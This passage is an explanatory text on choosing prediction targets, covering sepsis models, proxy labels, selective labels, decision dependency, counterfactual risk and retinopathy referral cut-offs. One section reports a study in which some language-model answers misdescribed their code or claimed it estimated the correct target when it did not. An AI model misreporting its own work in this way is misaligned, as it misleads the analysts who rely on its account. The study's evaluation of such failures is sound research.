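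*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's software on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, using a clinical definition of sepsis and excluding scores from after sepsis had begun. The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The software raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays but still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the software identified only 183 (7%) whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics. This figure is a better guide to the software's usefulness than the AUC, because these are the patients for whom an alert could have made a difference.

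*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 85% of the hospital stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers scored the same model on 77,582 stays and varied the point at which they stopped counting its predictions.

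| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance. About 5% of all stays involved sepsis, so staff learned almost nothing from an alert at that stage.

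Part of the fall has a simpler explanation, which is that earlier in a stay the model has less information and the patient may look less ill. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a basic model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they excluded predictions made after the first order. Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47, so more than half of its drop might have happened without any reliance on orders. The rest is consistent with the model having learned from clinicians' suspicion. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes with the same model. Outcomes could improve even if the model mostly reflects a doctor's suspicion, for instance if an alert prompts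 the rest of the team to act sooner.

### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis tool in 2022. It uses a different type of model, which each hospital can tune on its own patients. Its label is also new and comes from Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires both organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the inputs still include the medicines a patient has received.

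*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. Counting only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture lowered the second version's AUC only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. It therefore does much more than repeat clinicians' suspicions, although its inputs still include medicines. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

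Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version and that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second.

The new label still depends on what clinicians do. Under the study's version of Sepsis-3, an infection counts as suspected only if staff have ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so the study counted patients with untreated sepsis as healthy. The AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 shows that the model can identify patients before clinicians treat them, but not whether it can find patients the clinicians would have missed. The study also excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because these patients met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count and the model can't make reliable predictions for them.

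The label may also come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read case descriptions based on eight real patients with sepsis. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that gives three hours' warning of Sepsis-3 could therefore raise its alert four hours after these clinicians would have started treatment. They may have chosen to treat sooner in the survey than they would on a busy ward, but seven hours is large compared with the median warning times in the four health systems, which ranged from about 2 to 10 hours.

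### Arrests and errors in benefit claims

Arrest is a similar proxy for offending. An offence leads to an arrest only if someone reports it or the police see it, which is more likely in a heavily policed district. Coston cites research that questions the use of arrest because its accuracy as a measure of offending may differ by race. The police can also arrest someone who has done nothing, so arrest records contain false positives as well as omissions.

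An agency can describe a benefit claim correctly in its records and still not know whether it was fraudulent, because fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish. Coston reports that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions trained a fraud model on whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, a label that covers honest mistakes as well as fraud. Independent investigations later found that the model's errors varied with characteristics such as age and disability.

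This pattern can arise even when every group is equally honest. Suppose 2% of claims are fraudulent in each of two groups. The first group files simple claims, and another 3% of them contain honest mistakes. The second group has to fill in longer forms about their health, and the share with honest mistakes is 10%. A model trained to predict inaccuracies gives the groups average scores of 5% and 12%. If the model's only input is the claimant's group and the agency investigates every claim scoring above 10%, all the investigations fall on the second group, although fraud is equally common in both.

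Whether this is a mistake depends on what the agency does next. If it corrects payments, an inaccuracy is close to the true target, and checking the longer forms more often makes sense. If it suspends payments or treats people as suspects, the label is wrong for that purpose.

### When records are all there is

Need, offending and intent often aren't recorded directly, so a model has to be trained on whatever the records contain, but this doesn't justify any particular choice of record. The hospital's data contained total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions for the same patients, and the developers could have used any of them. Obermeyer and colleagues nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top 3% by changing the training target, without collecting new data or changing the type of model.

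Records also differ in how much they depend on access to care. A total bill reflects every decision to seek, offer and accept care. Once a patient has come to the clinic, a blood pressure reading depends on far fewer decisions, particularly if the staff measure everyone. Comparing a proxy with records like these readings can reveal a problem that no test on the proxy itself would find. Researchers discovered the gap in the cost score through this kind of comparison.

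The reply is stronger where all the available records have the same fault. If people with poor access to care have lower costs, fewer diagnoses and fewer blood tests, comparing these records may reveal little wrong. The cost study included only insured patients who were already in primary care, so it can't show how the score would treat people who rarely see a doctor. In the sepsis data, a patient whom nobody suspected of having an infection lacks both the label and the orders that might have revealed that the label was missing.

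In these cases, someone has to collect new information. A health system could examine a random sample of the people it covers, including those who have not made an appointment in years. A hospital could ask doctors to review a sample of patient notes for untreated sepsis, although the notes contain only what staff thought to measure and write down. Even a small sample can show whether a group's needs are missing from the records, and it would probably cost little compared with running a programme on the wrong label for years.

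## Outcomes altered by the decision itself

A record can be complete and free of errors and still mislead a model, because an earlier decision shaped what there was to record.

Selective labels arise when an outcome is recorded only for cases that received a particular decision. For example, a biopsy result exists only for people whose doctor ordered a biopsy. The biopsy doesn't change whether someone has cancer, so people without one also either have cancer or don't, but nobody has checked. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of bail, where a court can see whether defendants commit another offence before trial only if a judge has released them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples from laboratory testing, hiring, credit and social media moderation.

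Decision dependency arises when a decision changes the outcome. A hospital may know exactly which patients died, but the patients who got the best treatment survived more often because of it, so in the records they look like people who were never in much danger.

A child welfare agency's records can contain both selective labels and outcomes altered by the decision. When someone calls a hotline about a child, a call worker decides whether to open an investigation. Foster care placement is a selective label because it is recorded only for the cases the agency investigated. The agency knows whether anyone called again about each child within six months, but the decision can affect this outcome because an investigation can bring counselling and home visits, which may make another call less likely.

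### Why people who received help look safe

Consider two groups of patients whose doctors treated them at very different rates.

| | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Share who received treatment | Recorded risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 5% | 80% | 10% |
| Group B | 15% | 5% | 10% | 14% |

The recorded risk in group A is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%, or 10%. In group B it is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 15%, or 14%. A model trained on these records ranks group B above group A, although group A has twice the risk without treatment.

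If each group has 1,000 people, the doctors treated 900 people in all, and 240 people across both groups had a bad outcome. If a programme with room for 1,000 people follows the model and treats all of group B and nobody in group A, the number of bad outcomes rises to 350. Treating all of group A instead would have reduced it to 200. The model therefore leads to worse decisions than the doctors made, even though it predicts their records perfectly.

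*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) discusses a case from 1995, when Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, was on a team building models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit. His neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86. But a second program, which learned readable rules from the same data, had learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors said the likely reason was that they often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment cut their death rate. A hospital that relied on a model that had learned this pattern would have given patients with asthma low priority, even though their risk was low only because of the intensive care.

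To state the problem exactly, let X stand for a person's recorded characteristics, Y for the recorded outcome, and T for the decision, with T = 1 for people who received the intervention and T = 0 for those who did not. As before, Y(0) and Y(1) are the outcomes without and with the intervention. A model trained on all the records estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome under past decisions. A programme that wants to treat the people at highest risk needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention. If treated and untreated people with the same X are otherwise alike, the gap between these quantities is

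E[Y(0) | X] − E[Y | X] = P(T = 1 | X) × E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X],

which is the share who received treatment multiplied by its average benefit. The gap is 20 percentage points in group A (0.8 × 25) and 1 point in group B (0.1 × 10). Records therefore understate risk most for the people whom earlier decision-makers treated often and successfully. Where treatment was rare or did little, the gap is small.

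### Estimating risk without intervention

The simplest way to estimate E[Y(0) | X] is to train the model only on people who did not receive the intervention. This works because

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

The first equality assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the decision was unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment. Statisticians call this conditional ignorability. The second equality assumes consistency, meaning that an untreated person's recorded outcome is the outcome without treatment. Consistency would fail if, for example, treating some patients stopped an infection from spreading to others. In group A, 60 of the 200 untreated people had a bad outcome, which gives the correct risk of 30%.

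Developers can also weight each untreated person by the inverse of the chance of being untreated. Let w = 1/P(T = 0 | X) for untreated people and w = 0 for everyone else. Under the same assumptions,

E[wY | X] = P(T = 0 | X) × E[Y(0) | X] / P(T = 0 | X) = E[Y(0) | X].

Each untreated person in group A had a 20% chance of going untreated, so each counts as five people. The 60 bad outcomes become 300 out of 1,000, again 30%. In group B, each untreated person counts as 10/9 of a person, so the 135 bad outcomes become 150 out of 1,000.

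Both methods give the same answer here, but they can differ when a model is too simple to fit every group well. Group B outnumbers group A by 900 to 200 among the untreated, so a simple model trained on them would mainly fit group B. The weights restore the original balance of 1,000 to 1,000. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) suggests combining the two methods, by training on untreated cases with weights, when data are limited or the model's form may be wrong. Developers can treat selective labels in the same way, with "has a label" in place of "untreated".

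Such a model is also hard to test. A correct model gives group A a risk of 30%, but the records show 10%, so a test against recorded outcomes would make it look badly wrong. Testing only on untreated cases can mislead too, because they aren't typical. Coston and colleagues point out that call workers are more likely to investigate when the alleged abuser has a history of abuse. These cases come with longer files, so a model may rank them better than the cases that nobody investigated. They propose a "doubly robust" estimate, which combines a model of past decisions with a model of outcomes and is accurate if either one is right. They also show that adjusting a model to treat groups equally, as measured by recorded outcomes, can make it treat them less equally when measured by outcomes without intervention.

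### When similar cases always got the same decision

Both methods need overlap, meaning that every kind of person had some chance of going untreated. If doctors had sent every pneumonia patient with asthma to intensive care, there would be no untreated patients with asthma to learn from, and the weight would be 1/0. A model would still return a number for patients with asthma, but it would be a guess based on patients without asthma.

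Near-certain decisions also make risk estimates unreliable. If 99% of group A had received treatment, only 10 of the 1,000 people would be untreated, each with a weight of 100. We would expect 3 bad outcomes among them, for an estimated risk of 30%, but 1 or 5 would not be surprising and would change the estimate to 10% or 50%. Coston and colleagues note that developers can filter out cases where the decision was nearly certain. The programme then needs another way to decide those cases, and the obvious one is to keep deciding them as it did before.

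In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail under selective labels, even when the data contain everything that affected the decision. They propose using agreement among experts to supply the missing labels. If call workers almost never investigate a certain kind of call, the developer could label such calls as low-risk. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a method of this kind in simulations where outcomes were recorded only for investigated cases. The method did better than the alternatives except in the situation where it was known to fail. As with panels of graders, this approach risks turning the experts' shared mistakes into labels.

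### When decision-makers knew more than the data show

Now suppose that half of group A is frail, which doctors can see but nobody records. Without treatment, the risk is 50% for frail people and 10% for the others, so the average is still 30%. Doctors treat 95% of the frail people and 65% of the others, which is still 80% overall. The 200 untreated people now include only 25 frail people, and about 30 of the 200 have a bad outcome. Both methods therefore give an estimated risk of 15%, half the true figure and no higher than group B's, and a larger dataset would not correct the error.

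No test on the records can rule this out, because the missing information isn't in them. Coston and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for their child welfare data, which contain most of what call workers use to decide. The assumption is harder to accept when the decision-maker is a doctor who has examined the patient or a judge who has watched the defendant in court.

With selective labels, hidden information can even reverse a ranking. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) study acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Some forms show clearly on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but others can leave the ECG normal. Doctors may still order catheterisation, in which they pass a thin tube into the arteries to examine them directly, if a patient with a normal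 ECG has worrying symptoms or blood tests. A model that uses only the ECG doesn't have this information.

In a made-up example of this effect, doctors who see a normal ECG go by symptoms and test 90% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones, but they test 90% of both groups when the ECG is abnormal.

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 ill out of 1,000 (10%) | 280 ill out of 1,000 (28%) |
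| Tested patients | 90 ill out of 135 (67%) | 252 ill out of 900 (28%) |
| Untested patients | 10 ill out of 865 (1%) | 28 ill out of 100 (28%) |

A model trained on tested patients learns that a normal ECG signals higher risk than an abnormal one, although the opposite is true among patients in general and among untested patients.

Schubert and colleagues found signs of this in an American emergency department. They trained three models on patients who had undergone catheterisation, with a stent or bypass operation within 10 days as the label. Among catheterised patients, the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770 for this label. Among patients who had not been catheterised, their AUCs for serious heart events within 30 days were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing. The drop is hard to interpret because the two outcomes differ. A second experiment is more informative because it changed only the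 training label and kept the patients and outcome the same. The researchers trained these models on data from Chongqing, China, where every patient had their arteries examined. On the untested American patients, models trained on forms of the disease that show on an ECG had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.310.

Differences between decision-makers can supply some of the missing information. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) starts from the fact that one person might have labelled a case that another left unlabelled. In a hypothetical clinic, patients see one of two doctors at random. The first orders biopsies for 20 patients in every 100 and finds 6 cancers, and the second orders 40 and finds 8. If the second doctor would also have tested everyone the first did, the extra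 20 patients have 2 cancers, a rate of 10%. This comparison cannot be used to estimate the rate among the 60 patients whom neither doctor would test.

Without such differences, the records may only narrow the answer to a range. If 300 people in 1,000 have a biopsy and 60 of them have cancer, the share of all 1,000 with cancer could be anywhere from 6% to 76%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses such ranges to compare algorithms with human decision-makers who know more than the data show. It obtains single answers only by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded characteristics, outcomes are missing at random and every case had some chance of being labeled.

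### Target specification bias

Tal argues that the pneumonia model had a distinct kind of bias, which better data would not have fixed. The labels correctly recorded the deaths from pneumonia, but the doctors wanted to know what would have happened if all the patients had received the same care. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias. It differs from errors in collecting the data, such as a clerk entering a positive test as negative, and from label bias, which arises when a test misses a disease that is there.

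More data from the same hospital would not have helped, because its doctors would have kept treating patients with asthma differently. Choosing another label would not have helped either. A developer who uses cost as a proxy for illness can switch to a measure of illness, but even a perfect measure would only record how ill patients became with the care they received.

Tal compares the problem to building atomic clocks. The official definition of a second refers to a caesium atom free from all outside influences, which no laboratory can produce. Physicists therefore vary conditions such as the density of the atoms, calculate how the clock would run at zero density and add the uncertainty of that calculation to the clock's margin of error. Tal wants developers likewise to specify the imagined conditions, study how real practice differed from them and report the model's accuracy against that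 standard. On this view, fairness and accuracy need not conflict. Correcting the pneumonia model to give patients with asthma high priority would have improved both.

Tal argues that judging a model's accuracy only by whether it matches reliable records confuses the labels with what the decision-maker wants to know, even if nobody designed the model to predict hypothetical situations. That seems right for a tool that guides treatment, since a hospital has little use for a correct forecast of its doctors' results if the forecast then changes what they do.

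But "better data" must mean more or cleaner records of the same practice, because data from a randomised trial would help a great deal, and so would a record of why each doctor chose a treatment. Tal also recognises a limit to the comparison with clocks. Physicists can change the density of atoms as they please, but a hospital can't withhold special care from patients with asthma to see how many die.

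Developers also have to decide what "without intervention" means. For pneumonia, Y(0) should be the outcome with ordinary care at home, rather than with no treatment at all, because the doctors were choosing between hospital care and care at home.

### Risk without intervention as a proxy for benefit

A high risk without treatment, E[Y(0) | X], doesn't guarantee a large benefit from treatment, as with the retina that is past repair. Group A has both the higher risk and the larger benefit, but a third group with a risk of 40% without treatment and 38% with it would rank first by risk and last by benefit. In overdiagnosis, a screen finds a tumour that would never have caused harm, so the person gains nothing from the finding.

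Liu and colleagues describe an American scheme that predicts how long people will claim unemployment benefit and sends those with the longest predicted claims to compulsory job services. In a 2003 study, Black and colleagues developed a model that predicted claim length better than other states' models. But predicted claim length was generally unrelated to how much the services helped, so a more accurate forecast would have done little to direct the services to those who would benefit.

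Their second example comes from Cook County, Illinois, which for a time recommended supervised release before trial for defendants above a risk threshold. Liu and colleagues estimate that supervision was slightly more effective at preventing missed court dates among riskier defendants, but that its effect also differed considerably by race, which a threshold on risk alone would not account for.

Predicting risk is enough when the intervention works about equally well for everyone. If treatment cuts each person's risk by the same proportion, people with twice the risk get twice the benefit, so ranking people by risk gives the same order as ranking them by benefit. Liu and colleagues suggest that cash grants to prevent homelessness in Los Angeles might come close to this, if the grants are so effective that differences between people don't matter.

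A programme may also have good reasons to rank people by risk when risk is an imperfect guide to benefit. It may believe that the worst-off people have the strongest claim to help, even if others would gain more. Benefit is also much harder to estimate than risk. With 1,000 untreated people, an estimated risk of 10% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. If 1,000 similar people receive treatment and have a risk of 8%, the estimated benefit is 2 points with a margin of error of 2.5, so the true benefit could be zero. Finding out which kinds of people benefit more than others would take far more data. Programmes that rank by risk because benefit is hard to estimate should still check, ideally in a trial, that the people at the top of the list gain from the intervention.

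### Whether language models choose the right target

Developers increasingly ask language models to write their prediction code, and analysts often defer to an AI system's choices. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether such code accounts for decision dependency. The study used 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six in August 2026 and five newer ones in late September.

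The test had three settings. In child welfare, the decision was whether to investigate a call, and the outcome was another call within six months. In healthcare, the decision was whether to enrol a patient in a care management programme, and the outcome was the patient's later costs. In employment, the decision was whether to enrol someone in job training, and the outcome was their later earnings. Each request contained a description of the data, ten example rows and an instruction to write Python code. The models answered every version of every request 30 times, giving 9,240 answers, including some for a second child welfare dataset that the researchers analysed separately.

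Code counted as aligned with the target if it estimated the expected outcome without intervention. It could do so by training only on untreated cases, by weighting them, or by training on all cases with the decision as an input and then setting that input to "no intervention" for each prediction. The researchers did not run the code. Claude Opus 4.8, also one of the six older models tested, scored it. On this measure, its scores matched one researcher's for 104 of 105 sample answers from newer models.

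The seven versions of each request differed only in how much guidance they added. The table gives the share of answers with aligned code, first for the six older models and then for the five newer ones.

| Guidance added | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 23% | 0%, 2% | 20%, 78% |
| How the predictions will be used, and that the decision may affect outcomes | 51%, 100% | 57%, 99% | 51%, 99% |
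| The same, with a brief mention of the target | 56%, 99% | 67%, 99% | 79%, 100% |
| The same, with the target spelled out | 68%, 100% | 72%, 99% | 78%, 100% |
| The target as a formula, with the ignorability assumption | 93%, 100% | 96%, 100% | 99%, 100% |
| An instruction to train only on untreated cases, with the reason | 99%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| The formula, the assumption and the instruction | 99%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 99%, 100% |

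Even without added guidance, the models had the facts they needed in the child welfare request, which stated that families under investigation were referred for counselling and home visits. Among the newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote aligned code in 24 of 30 answers to this request, Claude Fable 5.1 in 7 and GPT-6 Sol in 3. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better on employment because the job training data are well known in research on cause and effect, which the models may have been trained on.

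Many answers explained the problem but included code that did not address it. In child welfare, GPT-6 Astra described the problem in 28 of 30 answers but never addressed it in code. Across the newer models combined, this mismatch appeared in 57% of child welfare answers, 40% of healthcare answers and 14% of employment answers. Most of these answers warned the reader that the code did not estimate outcomes without intervention. All 21 employment answers and 63 of the 86 child welfare answers did so, but only 25 of the 60 healthcare answers did.

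Some answers were misleading because they claimed to estimate the right target when the code did not, or misdescribed the code. This happened in 8.1% of the older models' answers to the three plain-language prompts and in 3.8% of their answers to the prompt without guidance. For the newer models, the figures were 0.15% and 1.1%.

Full instructions solved the coding problem, but most aligned answers still didn't state the assumptions behind the method. When the prompt told the models to train only on untreated cases, 2.4% of the older models' aligned answers and 21.1% of the newer models' named any assumption that would make this valid. Most users would get no warning that the method fails if decision-makers had information that isn't in the data.

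The low scores without guidance should be interpreted with caution. The child welfare prompt asked for a model of the recorded outcome, so an answer that predicted it and warned about its limits had followed the request. The practical harm from ignoring the decision also varies. In the researchers' made-up child welfare records, the agency investigated 51% of calls, and investigation cut the risk of another call from 30% to 10%. Ignoring the decision would understate the average risk by about 10 percentage points. The real records behind these data suggest a smaller effect, from 30% to 20%. In healthcare, only 0.9% of patients had enrolled, so the average error from ignoring enrolment would be small, although it could matter for the sickest patients if they made up most of those enrolled. Aligned code would also still predict cost instead of health.

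### Feedback from a model into later labels

A model in use changes the records that its successor will learn from. Suppose the risk without treatment is 30% in group A and 15% in group B. A programme starts with a correct model, so it treats everyone in group A and nobody in group B. In the new records, the risk is 5% in group A and still 15% in group B. A second model trained on them reverses the ranking, so the programme treats group B and stops treating group A, where the risk returns to 30%. The third model reverses the ranking again. Training the second model only on untreated cases would not help, because there are none in group A.

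A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose some patients have a 90% risk of death with basic care and a 60% risk with intensive care. If a model trained on past basic care puts their risk at 90%, doctors may decide that intensive care is pointless. About 90% then die, the model looks accurate, and a new model trained on those outcomes gives the same figure. Van Amsterdam and colleagues, in a 2025 paper cited by *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026), call such cases harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that change what they predict, warns that such a model can entrench existing bias. If a marginalised group received worse care in the past, predictions based on its death rate can become a reason to keep giving the group worse care.

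The review also describes how staff may lose trust in a model that is helping them and stop relying on it. When they act on a correct warning and prevent the outcome, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

With selective labels, the cases a model misses can go unrecorded. If it gives low scores to an unusual kind of tumour, nobody with that tumour gets a biopsy, and the next dataset contains no confirmed cases of it. A developer who treats people without a biopsy as healthy will train the next model to give these tumours even lower scores.

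A programme can break these loops by making some decisions at random. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the example of a model that predicts hospital readmission, where some patients would not receive the treatment the model recommends. Their outcomes would show what happens without the treatment, and because these patients are chosen at random, neither hidden information nor a lack of overlap can distort the estimate.

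Doing this is much more harmful when correcting decision dependency than when correcting selective labels. To correct selective labels, a programme can test a few randomly chosen people with low scores, which uses some appointments and causes some needless worry. To correct decision dependency, it has to withhold an intervention from people it has rated as high risk. Withholding treatment from a random 5% of group A would leave 50 people in every 1,000 untreated and lead to 12 or 13 additional bad outcomes. That is hard to justify when doctors know that the treatment works. It is easier to justify when they don't, or when there are too few places for everyone and some people will go without in any case.

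## Graded outcomes and where to cut them

Referral is a yes-or-no decision, but most diseases have degrees of severity. To train a model on yes-or-no labels from graded records, the developer first has to choose a cut-off, the lowest grade that counts as positive. If the cut-off is poorly chosen, the screening programme may not be able to refer the right set of patients at any threshold it later sets on the model's score.

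### The retinopathy scale and its usual cut-off

*Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics* (Cruz, Limaye and Christopher, 2026) describes two scales for diabetic retinopathy. Clinical trials use one with 15 steps, while clinics and screening programmes more often use the five-step International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale. The grade descriptions below follow *Testing a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Baget-Bernaldiz, Romero-Aroca and colleagues, 2021), which itself merged the last two grades.

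| Grade | What the grader sees |
|---|---|
| None | No signs of retinopathy |
| Mild | Only microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the vessel walls |
| Moderate | More than microaneurysms, but less than severe |
| Severe | More than 20 bleeds in each quarter of the retina, beaded veins in two quarters, or abnormal small vessels within the retina in one |
| Proliferative | New vessels growing |

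All three autonomous systems that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised for diabetic retinopathy put the cut-off between mild and moderate disease, so anything "more than mild" is positive. Accuracy figures give little help in choosing a cut-off, because they can be similar at different cut-offs. In the trial of EyeArt, one of the three, sensitivity was 95.5% and specificity 85.0% for more-than-mild retinopathy, and 95.1% and 89.0% for retinopathy that threatens sight.

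An eye with a few small bleeds gets the same "more than mild" label as one with new vessels that could soon destroy its sight. A model trained on this label learns to predict how likely an eye is to be positive, not how much the patient needs a doctor. Eyes with severe disease often get higher scores, but only because they are easier to recognise.

### Four patients and three cut-offs

Suppose a referral costs 1 unit. A patient gains nothing from it if their disease is mild, 4 units if it is moderate and 20 if it is severe. The table gives four patients' chances of each grade and the net gain from referring each patient.

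| Patient | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Any disease | Moderate or worse | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | −1.0 |
| B | 5% | 5% | 5% | 15% | 10% | +0.2 |
| C | 0% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% | −0.2 |
| D | 0% | 30% | 0% | 30% | 30% | +0.2 |

The expected gain for B is 0.05 × 4 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.2, which leaves 0.2 after the cost. The programme should refer only B and D.

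No yes-or-no target leads to that result. A perfect model of "any disease" ranks B last, so a programme would have to refer everyone to refer B. A perfect model of "moderate or worse" ranks C above B, so a programme can't refer B without also referring C. A perfect model of "severe" ranks B first but gives D a score of zero, the same as A and C.

The trouble comes from differences in how severe the disease is likely to be if it is there. The net gain can also be written as

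4 × P(moderate or worse) + 16 × P(severe) − 1.

If a share s of moderate-or-worse cases are severe, this becomes (4 + 16s) × P(moderate or worse) − 1, and the right threshold on "moderate or worse" is 1/(4 + 16s). A single cut-off works well when s is the same for everybody. But s is one half for B, which gives a threshold of 8.3%, and zero for C and D, which gives 25%. In the Spanish screening photographs that Baget-Bernaldiz and colleagues used, 597 of the 1,581 referable images were severe or proliferative. A programme that used this proportion as s for everyone would set its threshold at about 10% and refer C along with D.

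### Referring on expected gain

Instead of choosing a cut-off, a programme can have the model predict the probability of each grade, p₁, p₂ and so on, and attach a gain to each, g₁, g₂ and so on. It then refers the patient when

p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + … > cost of referral.

The threshold for a yes-or-no disease is the special case with only one grade of illness.

The same calculation can choose between kinds of appointment. Suppose an urgent appointment costs 1.5 instead of 1 and raises the gain for severe disease from 20 to 32, without changing the gain for moderate disease. B and D each have a net gain of 0.2 from a routine appointment, so they ranked equally when that was the only kind. An urgent appointment has a net gain of 0.3 for B and −0.3 for D, so B should have an urgent appointment and D a routine one.

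This method needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 5% of the people given a 5% chance of severe disease have it. Small errors matter most for the severe grades. If B's chance of severe disease were 4% instead of 5%, the net gain would be zero, while D's chance of moderate disease could fall by five points before the decision changed. Checking a 5% prediction to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 people with similar predictions, and severe disease is usually the grade with the fewest cases.

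Using separate probabilities also requires agreed values for each grade of disease. B's referral stops being worthwhile if severe disease is worth less than 16, and C's becomes worthwhile if moderate disease is worth more than 5. Doctors may well disagree by that much. But a cut-off sets values too, because counting everything from moderate upwards as positive in effect gives moderate and severe disease the same value and mild disease none. With separate probabilities, the programme can at least change its values without retraining the model.

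### Training a model on grades

Most systems for grading retinopathy treat the grades as separate classes, as *Uncertainty-Aware Ordinal Deep Learning for cross-Dataset Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (2026) notes. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct grade. This loss ignores the order of the grades, so if a model gives a severe eye a 60% chance of being severe, the loss is the same whether the other 40% is on "moderate" or on "none". But cross-entropy is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so with enough data the model learns the probabilities needed to calculate the expected gain.

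Ordinal methods make use of the order, which can help when data are scarce. CORAL, a common one, replaces the choice among five grades with four yes-or-no questions: is the eye worse than "none", worse than "mild", and so on. Dvora, Haba and Singer (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications*, explain that the questions share the same weights and differ only in a constant, which stops the answers from contradicting each other. In symbols,

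P(grade > k | x) = σ(f(x) + bₖ),

where f(x) is one score for the image, bₖ is the constant for cut-off k, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability.

To get this consistency, CORAL gives each eye only one score, f, so it ranks the eyes in the same order at every cut-off. Patient B ranks below C on "moderate or worse" but above C on "severe", so CORAL can't rank them correctly at both cut-offs, however much data it has. It suits a disease whose grades all depend on one underlying severity score, but in that case a model with a single cut-off could rank the patients correctly too.

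Another approach is to penalise some mistakes more than others. Dvora and colleagues add a table of penalties to the cross-entropy loss. In one of their examples, the penalty is 8 for grading an eye one step too low, 4 for one step too high, and 20 for four steps too low. These penalties depend only on the error's size and direction. Calling a moderate eye mild gets a penalty of 8, and so does calling a proliferative eye severe, although only the first mistake stops a referral. The method accepts any table, so a developer could instead enter penalties for wrong referral decisions.

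Penalising some errors more than others can also distort the probabilities. If the loss penalises missed severe disease heavily, the model learns to overstate the chance of severe disease, and a programme that multiplied this chance by a gain of 20 would count severity twice. Common remedies for rare grades have a similar effect. Kundu (2026), in *ORViT-DR*, weights the classes differently in the loss, while *Mobile-Ready Automated Triage of Diabetic Retinopathy Using Digital Fundus Images* (2026) uses rare grades in training more often than they occur. Suppose severe disease makes up 2% of cases but half of the training examples. A patient with a 5% chance of severe disease would then appear to have a 72% chance. Developers can correct for this with the true frequencies, but the correction is not automatic.

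A model can also predict a single continuous number, and the obvious label is the grade, from 0 for none to 3 for severe in the example of the four patients. The average grade is 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.6 for D, so B is last again. This numbering makes the step from none to mild equal to the step from moderate to severe. If the labels are the gains (0, 0, 4 and 20), the model correctly predicts 0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.2 for A to D, but it needs retraining whenever the values change.

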